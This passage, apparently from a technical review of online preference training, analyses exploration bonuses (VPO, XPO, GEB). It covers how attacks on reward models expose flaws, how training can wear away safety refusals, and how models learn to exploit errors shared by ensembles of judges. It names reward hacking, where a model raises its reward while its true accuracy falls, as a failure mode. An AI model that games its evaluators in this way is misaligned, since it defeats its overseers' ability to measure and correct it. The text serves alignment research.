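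Bukharin and colleagues avoid most of this work by labeling the attacker's responses automatically. They pair each one with an ordinary response that the target reward model rates above average, mark the ordinary one as preferred, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Language models trained with the retrained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. The best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before quality began to fall. The process took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224.

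Using more than about 1,000 pairs in the repair made the results worse, possibly because the attacker's responses were too similar to one another. The automatic labeling also treats an unusual response as worse whenever the second reward model rates it poorly. If the second model underrated B because it was trained on few responses like it, the procedure would mark B as the loser and train the judge to reject an excellent answer. In about a fifth of the Nemotron-4 comparisons, people did not prefer the ordinary response, so automatic labels for those would have been wrong or at least doubtful.

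Human labels are more reliable here but slower to collect, and Bukharin and colleagues say that using human annotators to find a reward model's errors would be expensive and difficult. Teams that collect human preferences in batches have typically done so about once a week (see the first section). Between batches, a model trained online can make many updates against the same flawed judge, and an exploration bonus gives it more chances to find the flaw before new human labels arrive.

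Replacing people with AI judges removes the delay but can leave errors in place. In the table of attacks, people judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron successful, but Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. Part of the gap may come from a rule that an AI judge had to prefer the ordinary response in both possible orders, but under the same rule Llama 405B confirmed 99% of the attacks on Skywork and 82% of those on Nemotron-4. It therefore probably overrated many of the same responses as Llama-Nemotron, and using it to relabel them would have confirmed the original mistake. Bukharin and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because the attacker finds a response only if the two reward models disagree about it and so can miss an error that both share. An exploration bonus can lead to such a response without that disagreement, and training would then reinforce the error because neither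 model would give the response a low score.

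## Do exploration bonuses wear away safe behavior?

Reward hacking requires an error in the judge, but an exploration bonus can make a model lose safe habits even if the judge makes no mistakes. The bonus lowers the probability of whatever the reference model usually writes. If developers have already tuned the reference model to refuse dangerous requests, the bonus makes those refusals less likely, along with dull opening sentences.

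### How a bonus can reach refusals

Suppose a reference model refuses 99% of the time on a request it should refuse, and complies the other 1%. No one has compared the two kinds of reply yet, and the reward model allows their rewards to differ by at most 1. At β = 0.1, the calibrated value J* that optimistic training tries to raise is 0.53 if compliance gets the higher reward. It is only 0.009 if refusal does, because the model already refuses nearly every time and has little to gain from refusing more. Optimistic training therefore favors giving compliance the higher reward.

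The formula for the tuned model shows how much that bet changes. Dividing the probability of one reply by that of the other gives

π(comply)/π(refuse) = π_ref(comply)/π_ref(refuse) · exp((r(comply) − r(refuse))/β).

A gap of 1 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of complying by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model complies 1% of the time, the tuned model complies 99.6% of the time. The table shows the effect of the same gap for other values of β and for reference models that comply less often.

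| β | Odds multiplied by | Compliance, starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | ~100% | ~100% | 99.8% |

A gap of 1 is modest, since it corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The same multiplication happens without a bonus whenever the judge favors compliance by that margin. The bonus matters because it can create the gap for responses that no judge has evaluated. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments. They say the choice of β is important for safety and reliability, but their theory focuses on small values because these let a model move far enough from its reference to write something new.

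As an earlier section showed, gradient training may never reach this fit, because the bonus has no slope at the start and afterwards only pushes each response's probability further in the direction it has already moved. The bonus makes refusals rarer if training has already made them slightly rarer, and more common if training has made them more common. In practice, it is therefore more likely to amplify a loss of refusals than to start one.

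Refusals can be worded in many ways, so a bonus that lowers the probability of one stock refusal could harmlessly move the model to another. It could also move the model to answer the request, and nothing in the loss determines which happens.

### What limits the push

Because log π has no lower bound, something else has to limit the bonus. The theorem of Xie and colleagues assumes that no candidate model changes any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(V/β), but this does little to protect refusals. With V = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is again 22,000, so a refusal rate of 99% could fall to 0.0045% without violating the assumption.

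Their code enforces a looser version by clipping the log-ratios inside the bonus at ±500, so the bonus stops pushing only after a response has become about 10²¹⁷ times less likely.

The main limit on the bonus in their experiments was its strength, α. They set α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second, and zero in the third. If the code follows the printed loss, the first-round bonus was about 5,000 times weaker than DPO's initial push on a losing response, and the last round was plain DPO. Any loss of refusals in such a run would come mostly from DPO.

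### DPO can lose refusals on its own

DPO can make the preferred response less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

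They first produced the effect in the simplest setting they could find, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred token and then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
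|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | variants of Yes |

Probability often went to the opposite answer when the two tokens had similar meanings, but the displacement was harmless in the last row, where they had opposite meanings.

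An invented example shows how this can happen. Each word has two coordinates, the first for how strongly it denies something and the second for emphasis. No is at (1, 0), Never at (1.2, 0.5) and Yes at (−1, 0). A model scores each word by multiplying its coordinates by those of an internal state and adding the products. A DPO step that prefers No to Never moves the state in the direction No − Never, which is (−0.2, −0.5). This lowers the score of Never by 0.49 and of No by 0.2, and raises the score of Yes by 0.2. No has risen relative to Never, as DPO requires, but Yes has risen relative to both, because subtracting a strong denial from a weaker one gives a direction that points away from denial.

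The same thing can happen when a judge prefers one refusal to another. Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe prompts, using refusals as the preferred responses and no exploration bonus. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, which cut the odds of refusing by a factor of 5.8. If all the prompts were alike, a reward gap of only 0.18 in favor of compliance would have the same effect at β = 0.1.

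Online training tends to produce the pairs that cause this, in which both responses are refusals. If a model refuses 74.4% of unsafe prompts and generates both responses in each pair, at least 55% of the pairs for those prompts contain two refusals. The share is higher if the model refuses some unsafe prompts almost always and others rarely.

Razin and colleagues measure the overlap between two responses with their CHES score. They add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, multiply the two sums as in the example above, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs from the data prevented the decline in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

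Offline VPO adds that supervised term for pessimism, and the analysis by Razin and colleagues confirms that it reduces displacement. The online bonus is the same kind of term with its sign reversed, so applying it to preferred refusals would work directly against a known remedy for displacement.

### Applying the bonus only to losing responses

To protect the preferred response in each pair, Li and colleagues compute GEB's bonus only on the losing one. They borrow this idea from Chen and colleagues and describe it as common practice. XPO may be an exception, because Xie and colleagues report clipping the bonus's log-ratios for both winning and losing responses.

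Restricting the bonus to the losing response favors the winning response, whether or not it is a refusal. This helps when the judge prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, because the bonus then lowers the harmful answer's probability. When both responses are refusals, the bonus lowers the loser's probability and can also lower the winner's, because the two overlap. When the judge prefers the harmful answer, the bonus adds to DPO's push against the refusal.

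In the Mistral ablation mentioned earlier, the restricted bonus also had a higher win rate under the other two divergence penalties, by up to 2.6 points. But Li and colleagues did not report how the probability of preferred responses changed, and win rate does not measure refusals.

### When the reference model moves

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, so its protection depends on that model staying safe. Some training loops replace the reference model with the newest model after each round, so the changes from each round accumulate. If the reward is the same in every round, T rounds at strength β produce the same model as one round at β/T. For example, three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at about 0.033.

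Suppose the judge prefers compliance in 57% of comparisons, a reward gap of 0.3, and the original model complies with one request in a thousand. At β = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Round | Compliance, fixed reference | Compliance, reference updated | Divergence from the previous model (updated case) | Divergence from the original model (updated case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.04 nats | 0.04 nats |
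| 2 | 2.0% | 28.8% | 0.54 nats | 1.39 nats |
| 3 | 2.0% | 89.0% | 0.80 nats | 5.80 nats |

A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor never sees a divergence above 0.8 nats, even though the latest model is 5.8 nats from the original. Updating the reference model each round is not unsafe in itself, since it compounds a lean toward refusal in the same way. But repeated updates turn a preference too weak to matter in one round into the model's normal behavior.

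Updating the reference model changes the effect of a bonus calibrated to it. The bonus pushes away from whatever the new reference model usually writes, so if that model now usually complies, the bonus begins to favor refusals. The compounding in the table comes from the judge's bias and the moving penalty, and a bonus could either speed it up or interrupt it.

Xie and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference in all three rounds. In Li and colleagues' GEB algorithm, updating the reference is optional.

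### Harmful text as training data

An optimistic algorithm corrects a wrong guess about a response by generating that response and getting feedback on it. For a dangerous request, that means writing the dangerous answer, showing it to a judge and storing it in the dataset.

The number of such texts depends on how the method pairs responses. In the earlier example, the reference model refuses a request 99% of the time. If the bonus strength is again α = 20 and the judge correctly favors refusal by a gap of 1, about 23 comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer outweigh the bonus. But VPO draws both responses from the current model, which now complies 99.6% of the time, so fewer than 1% of its pairs contain both a refusal and a harmful answer. It would need about 2,600 pairs, which would include more than 5,000 harmful texts. XPO, in the form that its theorem covers, draws the second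 response from the reference model, so nearly every pair compares a harmful answer with a refusal, and about two dozen pairs are enough.

These counts assume that training finds the exact optimum in every round and that all requests of this kind share one reward. With bonuses as weak as those in the XPO experiments, the model would probably never make the bet. The comparison is still a reason to prefer pairs that include a response from the reference model. The published XPO runs did not use such pairs.

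Regret bounds treat harmful replies like any other poor replies. Working instructions for a weapon and a dull summary add the same amount to regret if they fall equally far short of the best reply. The bounds would therefore allow an algorithm to produce thousands of replies with weapon instructions if the labels led to a better final policy.

In a closed training run, harmful text reaches only the judge and the dataset. Human judges have to read it. Using an AI judge avoids this, but anyone who later obtains the dataset also obtains the text. The harm is more direct for a model that uses tools, because an exploratory action takes effect before anyone labels it.

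### What the experiments measured

The tests of VPO, XPO, SELM and GEB described in earlier sections mostly cover helpfulness, knowledge and reasoning. Those results, from Cen and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, don't include counts of refusals or harmful answers, so they don't show whether training with an exploration bonus makes a model refuse less often.

The measurement closest to safety is the TruthfulQA score in an extra set of XPO results, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. The fine-tuned starting model scored 53.4. After one, two and three rounds, iterative DPO scored 59.7, 60.7 and 61.8, while XPO scored 59.3, 59.7 and 59.7. Both methods made the model more truthful, but DPO's lead grew to 2.1 points. Exploration may have slightly reduced XPO's gain. The difference could also be noise, since Xie and colleagues ran each method once,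 and more than half of the final gap opened in the third round, when XPO's bonus was switched off.

### Where exploration could make a model safer

The argument about habits also applies to bad ones. A reference model that refuses most dangerous requests may still answer some kinds nearly every time, such as requests in an unusual form. If it refuses those only 1% of the time, the calculation at the start of this section reverses. The optimistic fit gives refusals the higher reward, and the tuned model refuses 99.6% of the time until labels confirm or correct that estimate. Without a bonus, only 2% of the pairs for such requests would contain both a refusal and an answer, so the model would be slow to learn the judge's preference for refusing.

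Exploration might also reduce likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should collect preferences between sufficiently distinct responses. A model that varies its behavior more would produce fewer pairs of near-identical refusals and more pairs of a refusal and an answer, which teach the intended lesson. This works only if the bonus changes what the model does, not just its phrasing, and the gains in variety that Li and colleagues measured were very small. It also requires some harmful text, because one response in each of these pairs must be a harmful answer.

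A drop in refusals can be an improvement. As the first section noted, tuning a model on a reward for safety can make it refuse every question, and a bonus that lowers the probability of refusals could lead such a model to give useful answers to harmless questions. A falling refusal rate is therefore ambiguous unless researchers measure it separately on harmful and harmless requests. The drop that Razin and colleagues found is easier to interpret because SORRY-Bench consists of unsafe requests.

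## Can training explore optimistically and still release a cautious model?

A developer can use one policy to take risks and collect labels, then use a more cautious rule to choose the model that users receive. As the bandit example in the first section showed, optimism relies on new labels to correct its mistakes, so a learner should turn pessimistic once collection stops.

### A cautious fit on exploratory data

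Suppose online training in the three-response example stops at β = 1 with the same record as in earlier sections, in which B has beaten A in 381 of 400 comparisons and C has won its only comparison by luck. A final fit with VPO's optimistic sign would give B and C equal shares, for a true average reward of 0. Fitting the same labels with the pessimistic sign raises the average to 0.37, as an earlier section showed.

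Exploration tends to leave the model still producing responses like C, because a bonus keeps moving it toward unfamiliar text until the final round. Exploration also helps pessimistic training, because how far that training falls short of the best policy depends on how well the data cover that policy.

XPO has no such final fit. It returns the model that scores best on validation data, and every candidate is trained with the optimistic loss. Validation is good at ranking models by average quality but often misses rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, a check of 1,000 responses will miss it about 90% of the time.

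Xiong and colleagues come closer to separating exploration from producing the model to release. Their online algorithm trains a main agent by maximum likelihood on the labels collected so far, with the usual KL penalty and no exploration bonus. A second policy, the enhancer, writes the other response in each pair. It looks for responses whose difference from the main agent's is most uncertain given past labels, and it may diverge from the main agent only as far as that uncertainty justifies. The developer releases the main agent from whichever round does best on a validation set.

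In their theory, the enhancer is unnecessary if the offline data cover the difference between the best policy and the reference model. The reference model can then write the second response. When there are about as many online labels as offline ones, the part of the error that depends on coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of online labels. They consider this balance realistic because LLaMA 2 used 1.5 million offline comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

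If the offline data are poor or absent, the enhancer has to explore. The number of labels needed is then about

d² / (γ²·ε²),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward, ε is the allowed shortfall, and γ is the constant from the second section that shrinks as reward gaps grow. With 10 features, weights bounded by 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 260,000 labels, ignoring logarithms and unstated constants. The bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, unlike VPO's. Both results assume that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

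The released agent is still a plain maximum-likelihood fit. Xiong and colleagues analyze pessimism only for data collected in advance, but one of their offline results would suit a final fit. If the learner subtracts a term for the uncertainty in the policy's average difference from the reference model, then with high probability the resulting policy is no worse than the reference model on the penalized objective, even if the data cover everything else poorly. Applying this result to exploratory data would require confidence intervals that remain valid when earlier labels influence which responses come next.

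That version is hard to optimize for a language model. A looser one subtracts an uncertainty Γ(y) from each response's reward, and it needs only a small change to DPO:

−Σ log σ( β·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) + Γ(winner) − Γ(loser) ).

In the example of C's lucky win, the learned reward is 3 and the lower bound is −3.7, so Γ is 6.7. The uncertainty term now more than accounts for the win, so the fit pushes C's probability down. But Γ is hard to compute for a neural network, and Xiong and colleagues call this an open problem.

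Their experiments therefore test online collection more than optimism. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter model learned from either 77,000 offline comparisons or 25,000 offline and 52,000 online ones. The reference model wrote the second response in each online comparison. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons and scored the results. The model trained with online data scored 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with online data on 42 of 100 prompts and offline DPO on 13.

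A second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, used an enhancer that generated eight responses and kept the one with the highest reward. This method selects for high predicted reward, not for uncertainty about the reward. After three rounds the model won 30.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, or 24.2% after correction for length, so longer answers accounted for part of the raw score. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested a pessimistic final fit on exploratory data.

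Such a fit reuses the labels, so it would take few extra resources compared with collecting them. Calibrating to the reference model's responses is safer here than imitating the winning responses, because exploration produces more responses that win by chance.

### One loss for bad labels, overoptimization and length

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both pessimism and optimism, but not in the same training run. Its method, DPO-COV, adds three terms to DPO: a correction for corrupted labels, VPO's term (pessimistic offline and optimistic online), and a penalty for each token of length. The online version has no final pessimistic step, and its theorem assumes the developer releases the model from a randomly chosen round.

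The correction for corrupted labels gives each pair its own adjustable error, with a penalty of λ per unit. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight approaches 1 as the model misorders the pair by a larger margin. With the correction, when each error is set to its best value, the weight can't exceed λ, which reduces the influence of mislabeled pairs. At λ = 0.7, the cap affects only pairs that the model misorders by more than 0.85 in reward. At λ = 0.1, it affects every pair that the model doesn't yet order correctly by at least 2.2.

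The guarantee doesn't cover this mechanism. The theorem requires λ to be at least σ(R), where R is the reward range. Then the cap affects only pairs that the model misorders by more than R. No such pairs exist when rewards lie between 0 and R, so the estimated errors are all zero and the theorem describes DPO with pessimism and a length penalty, trained on imperfect labels. For R = 1, λ must be at least 0.73, but the experiments used 0.7 and 0.1.

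The theorem's bound also keeps the standard 1/√N rate only if the total size of all label errors grows no faster than log N. Reversing a preference with a reward gap of 1 counts as an error of size 2, so, ignoring constants, a million comparisons could contain only about seven such reversals. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound stops improving with more data.

Some of the theory improves on earlier work. The factor that multiplies the error is 3 + e^R, compared with (1 + e^R)² in the work of Liu and colleagues. At a reward range R of 6, that is about 406 instead of 164,000. The offline result still needs a convex set of reward functions, a condition that Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic for language models.

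Chen and colleagues tested each term separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. They used about 7,000 human-style preference pairs offline and an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the online judge. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 4.92%.

| Terms added to DPO | Offline | Offline, 25% of labels changed | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29% | 6.03% | 6.58% |
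| Pessimism (offline) or optimism (online) | 5.50% | 5.92% | 6.23% |
| Corrupted-label correction | 7.04% | 6.80% | 7.03% |
| Length penalty | 7.30% | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| All three | 7.61% | 6.50% | 7.87% |

Few of these differences are reliable, because the table has no repeated runs and the benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives a win rate near 7% a sampling error of about 0.9 points. Pessimism alone and optimism alone both scored below plain DPO. In the full method, the pessimistic term was about a thousand times weaker than DPO's initial push on a winning response, so it probably contributed little to the higher score. The label correction was the most consistent, beating plain DPO in all three columns. The length penalty hardly shortened the answers, which averaged 706 tokens with the penalty alone and 709 with plain DPO.

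### Subtracting disagreement between reward models

An ensemble of reward models is a practical substitute for a confidence interval. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models separately, averaged their scores and subtracted a multiple of the variance between them. A developer could add the same quantity to the reward during exploration and subtract it before release.

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in a paper whose title asks whether ensembles are "helping or herding", found that they reduce it without eliminating it, because some errors are common to every member. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why. They write each judge's score as true quality plus an error, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of different judges. If every error has variance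 σ², then for J judges

variance of the average's error = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J.

Training can exploit the first quantity, and an ensemble can measure the second. With five judges and σ² = 1, the two quantities move in opposite directions.

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
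|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The penalty is therefore smallest where the ensemble is least reliable. If all five models give C a score of 3, the variance of their scores is zero, so the penalty is zero.

No rule can fix this using the scores alone. If we move some amount h(y) from the judges' shared error into the true quality of each response y, every score and every disagreement between judges stays the same. The scores would therefore be identical whether C is excellent or all the judges overrate it. Only outside evidence, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer, can distinguish the two cases.

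Outside evidence has errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that when a single stronger judge is the standard, its noise cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Using two standards with independent errors removes the problem, but two related language models are unlikely to have independent errors. In one of their audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate used a learned judge as its standard, so the real number may be higher.

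Afrin and Shihab also bound how much judges overrate a response chosen for its high score. If a developer picks the response with the highest average score from K candidates, the judges overrate it by at most √(2v·log K) on average, after setting aside any offset common to all responses to the prompt. Here v bounds the spread of the error in the judges' average score (its variance, if errors are normal). Going from 32 candidates to a million only doubles the bound. But the bound assumes that errors stay within the same spread as the search adapts, and Afrin and Shihab say that it does not cover full training, in which the policy and its data evolve together. It therefore does not cover training with a bonus.

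The main test covered selecting answers, not training. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 held-out school mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of them. The single judge that had looked best beforehand picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the plain average of five judges for 12, and the average with a disagreement penalty for 13. The one-problem difference between the two averages is no evidence that the penalty helps. Averaging alone reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answers.

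*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging by proving a rate at which ensembles reduce reward hacking. The proof treats the reward models as draws from a distribution, such as models from repeated training runs. Averaging more of them brings the result closer to the distribution's mean, but that mean still overrates C if every run does.

Training can lead a language model to exploit errors that most evaluators in an ensemble share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with several evaluators instead of one. The reward curve became smoother, and accuracy rose at first. Later, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as it had with a single evaluator. The model had settled on reasoning patterns that most evaluators rewarded even though the solutions were wrong.

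Results are no better for using disagreement to collect labels. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did not beat choosing them at random. In their own small trial, Afrin and Shihab trained DPO on pairs chosen by disagreement, but with three training seeds they could neither show a benefit nor rule one out.

Ensembles also take more compute, since every member must score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews lighter designs, in which the members share one large network and differ only in small added parts. Sharing a network may weaken the protection. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members which already differed before reward training helped more than members which differed only during it, and a shared network removes those earlier differences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported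 Regularization* (2025) notes that one standard way of combining an ensemble can be so conservative that it lowers performance.

### A separate score for harm

With a single reward, a developer must be equally optimistic about a response's helpfulness and its harmlessness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, each from its own set of human judgments. It then trains the language model to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping average harm below a limit. A penalty on harm enforces the limit, increasing when average harm exceeds it and decreasing otherwise. Neither score is adjusted for uncertainty.

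An exploring version would use a high plausible estimate of helpfulness and a high plausible estimate of harm. For a fixed price p, the tuned model is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − p·c(y))/β) / Z,

where c(y) is the harm estimate, from 0 to 1. The table applies this to a rare response that the reference model gives 1% of the time, at β = 0.1 and p = 1.5. The usual response is harmless, and the optimistic estimate puts the rare one ahead by 1 in helpfulness.

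| Rare response | High estimate of harm | Share, helpfulness only | Share, with harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a dangerous request, unlabeled | 1 | 99.6% | 0.007% |
| Excellent answer to a harmless request, unlabeled | 1 | 99.6% | 0.007% |
| Excellent answer to a harmless request, labeled harmless | 0.1 | 99.6% | 98.0% |

The harm score prevents the bet against refusals described in the previous section, but it also stops the model from trying the excellent answer, because the two look equally risky without labels. The constraint allows exploration only if the harm model can recognize harmless text from labels on other responses. If about 30 labeled answers of one kind are all harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm for that kind is 10%.

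A developer could avoid this deadlock by applying the harm limit only to the released model. The exploring policy would then write harmful text for the harm judge to label, and the released model would keep only what the judge had labeled acceptable. This would carry the risks to annotators and datasets described in the previous section. If the model uses tools, the limit would also have to apply during exploration, because exploratory actions take effect immediately.

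The harm judge becomes the critical part of this design. Its upper bound protects against having too few labels, but not against a judge that consistently misses some kind of harm. Using two scores helps if their errors are independent: if each missed one bad response in a thousand, only one in a million would get past both. But two models trained on similar data may share errors, as members of an ensemble do.

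A limit on average harm can also allow harmful answers to rare prompts, and uncertainty estimates don't fix this. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a model can answer all of them, cause no harm on the rest, and still meet a limit of 0.01 on average harm. A separate limit for dangerous prompts would prevent this, but someone has to identify those prompts first.

There is little evidence for combining an optimistic helpfulness score with a pessimistic harm limit. The published experiments for VPO, XPO, SELM and GEB don't test this combination because each method learns from a single preference label per pair.
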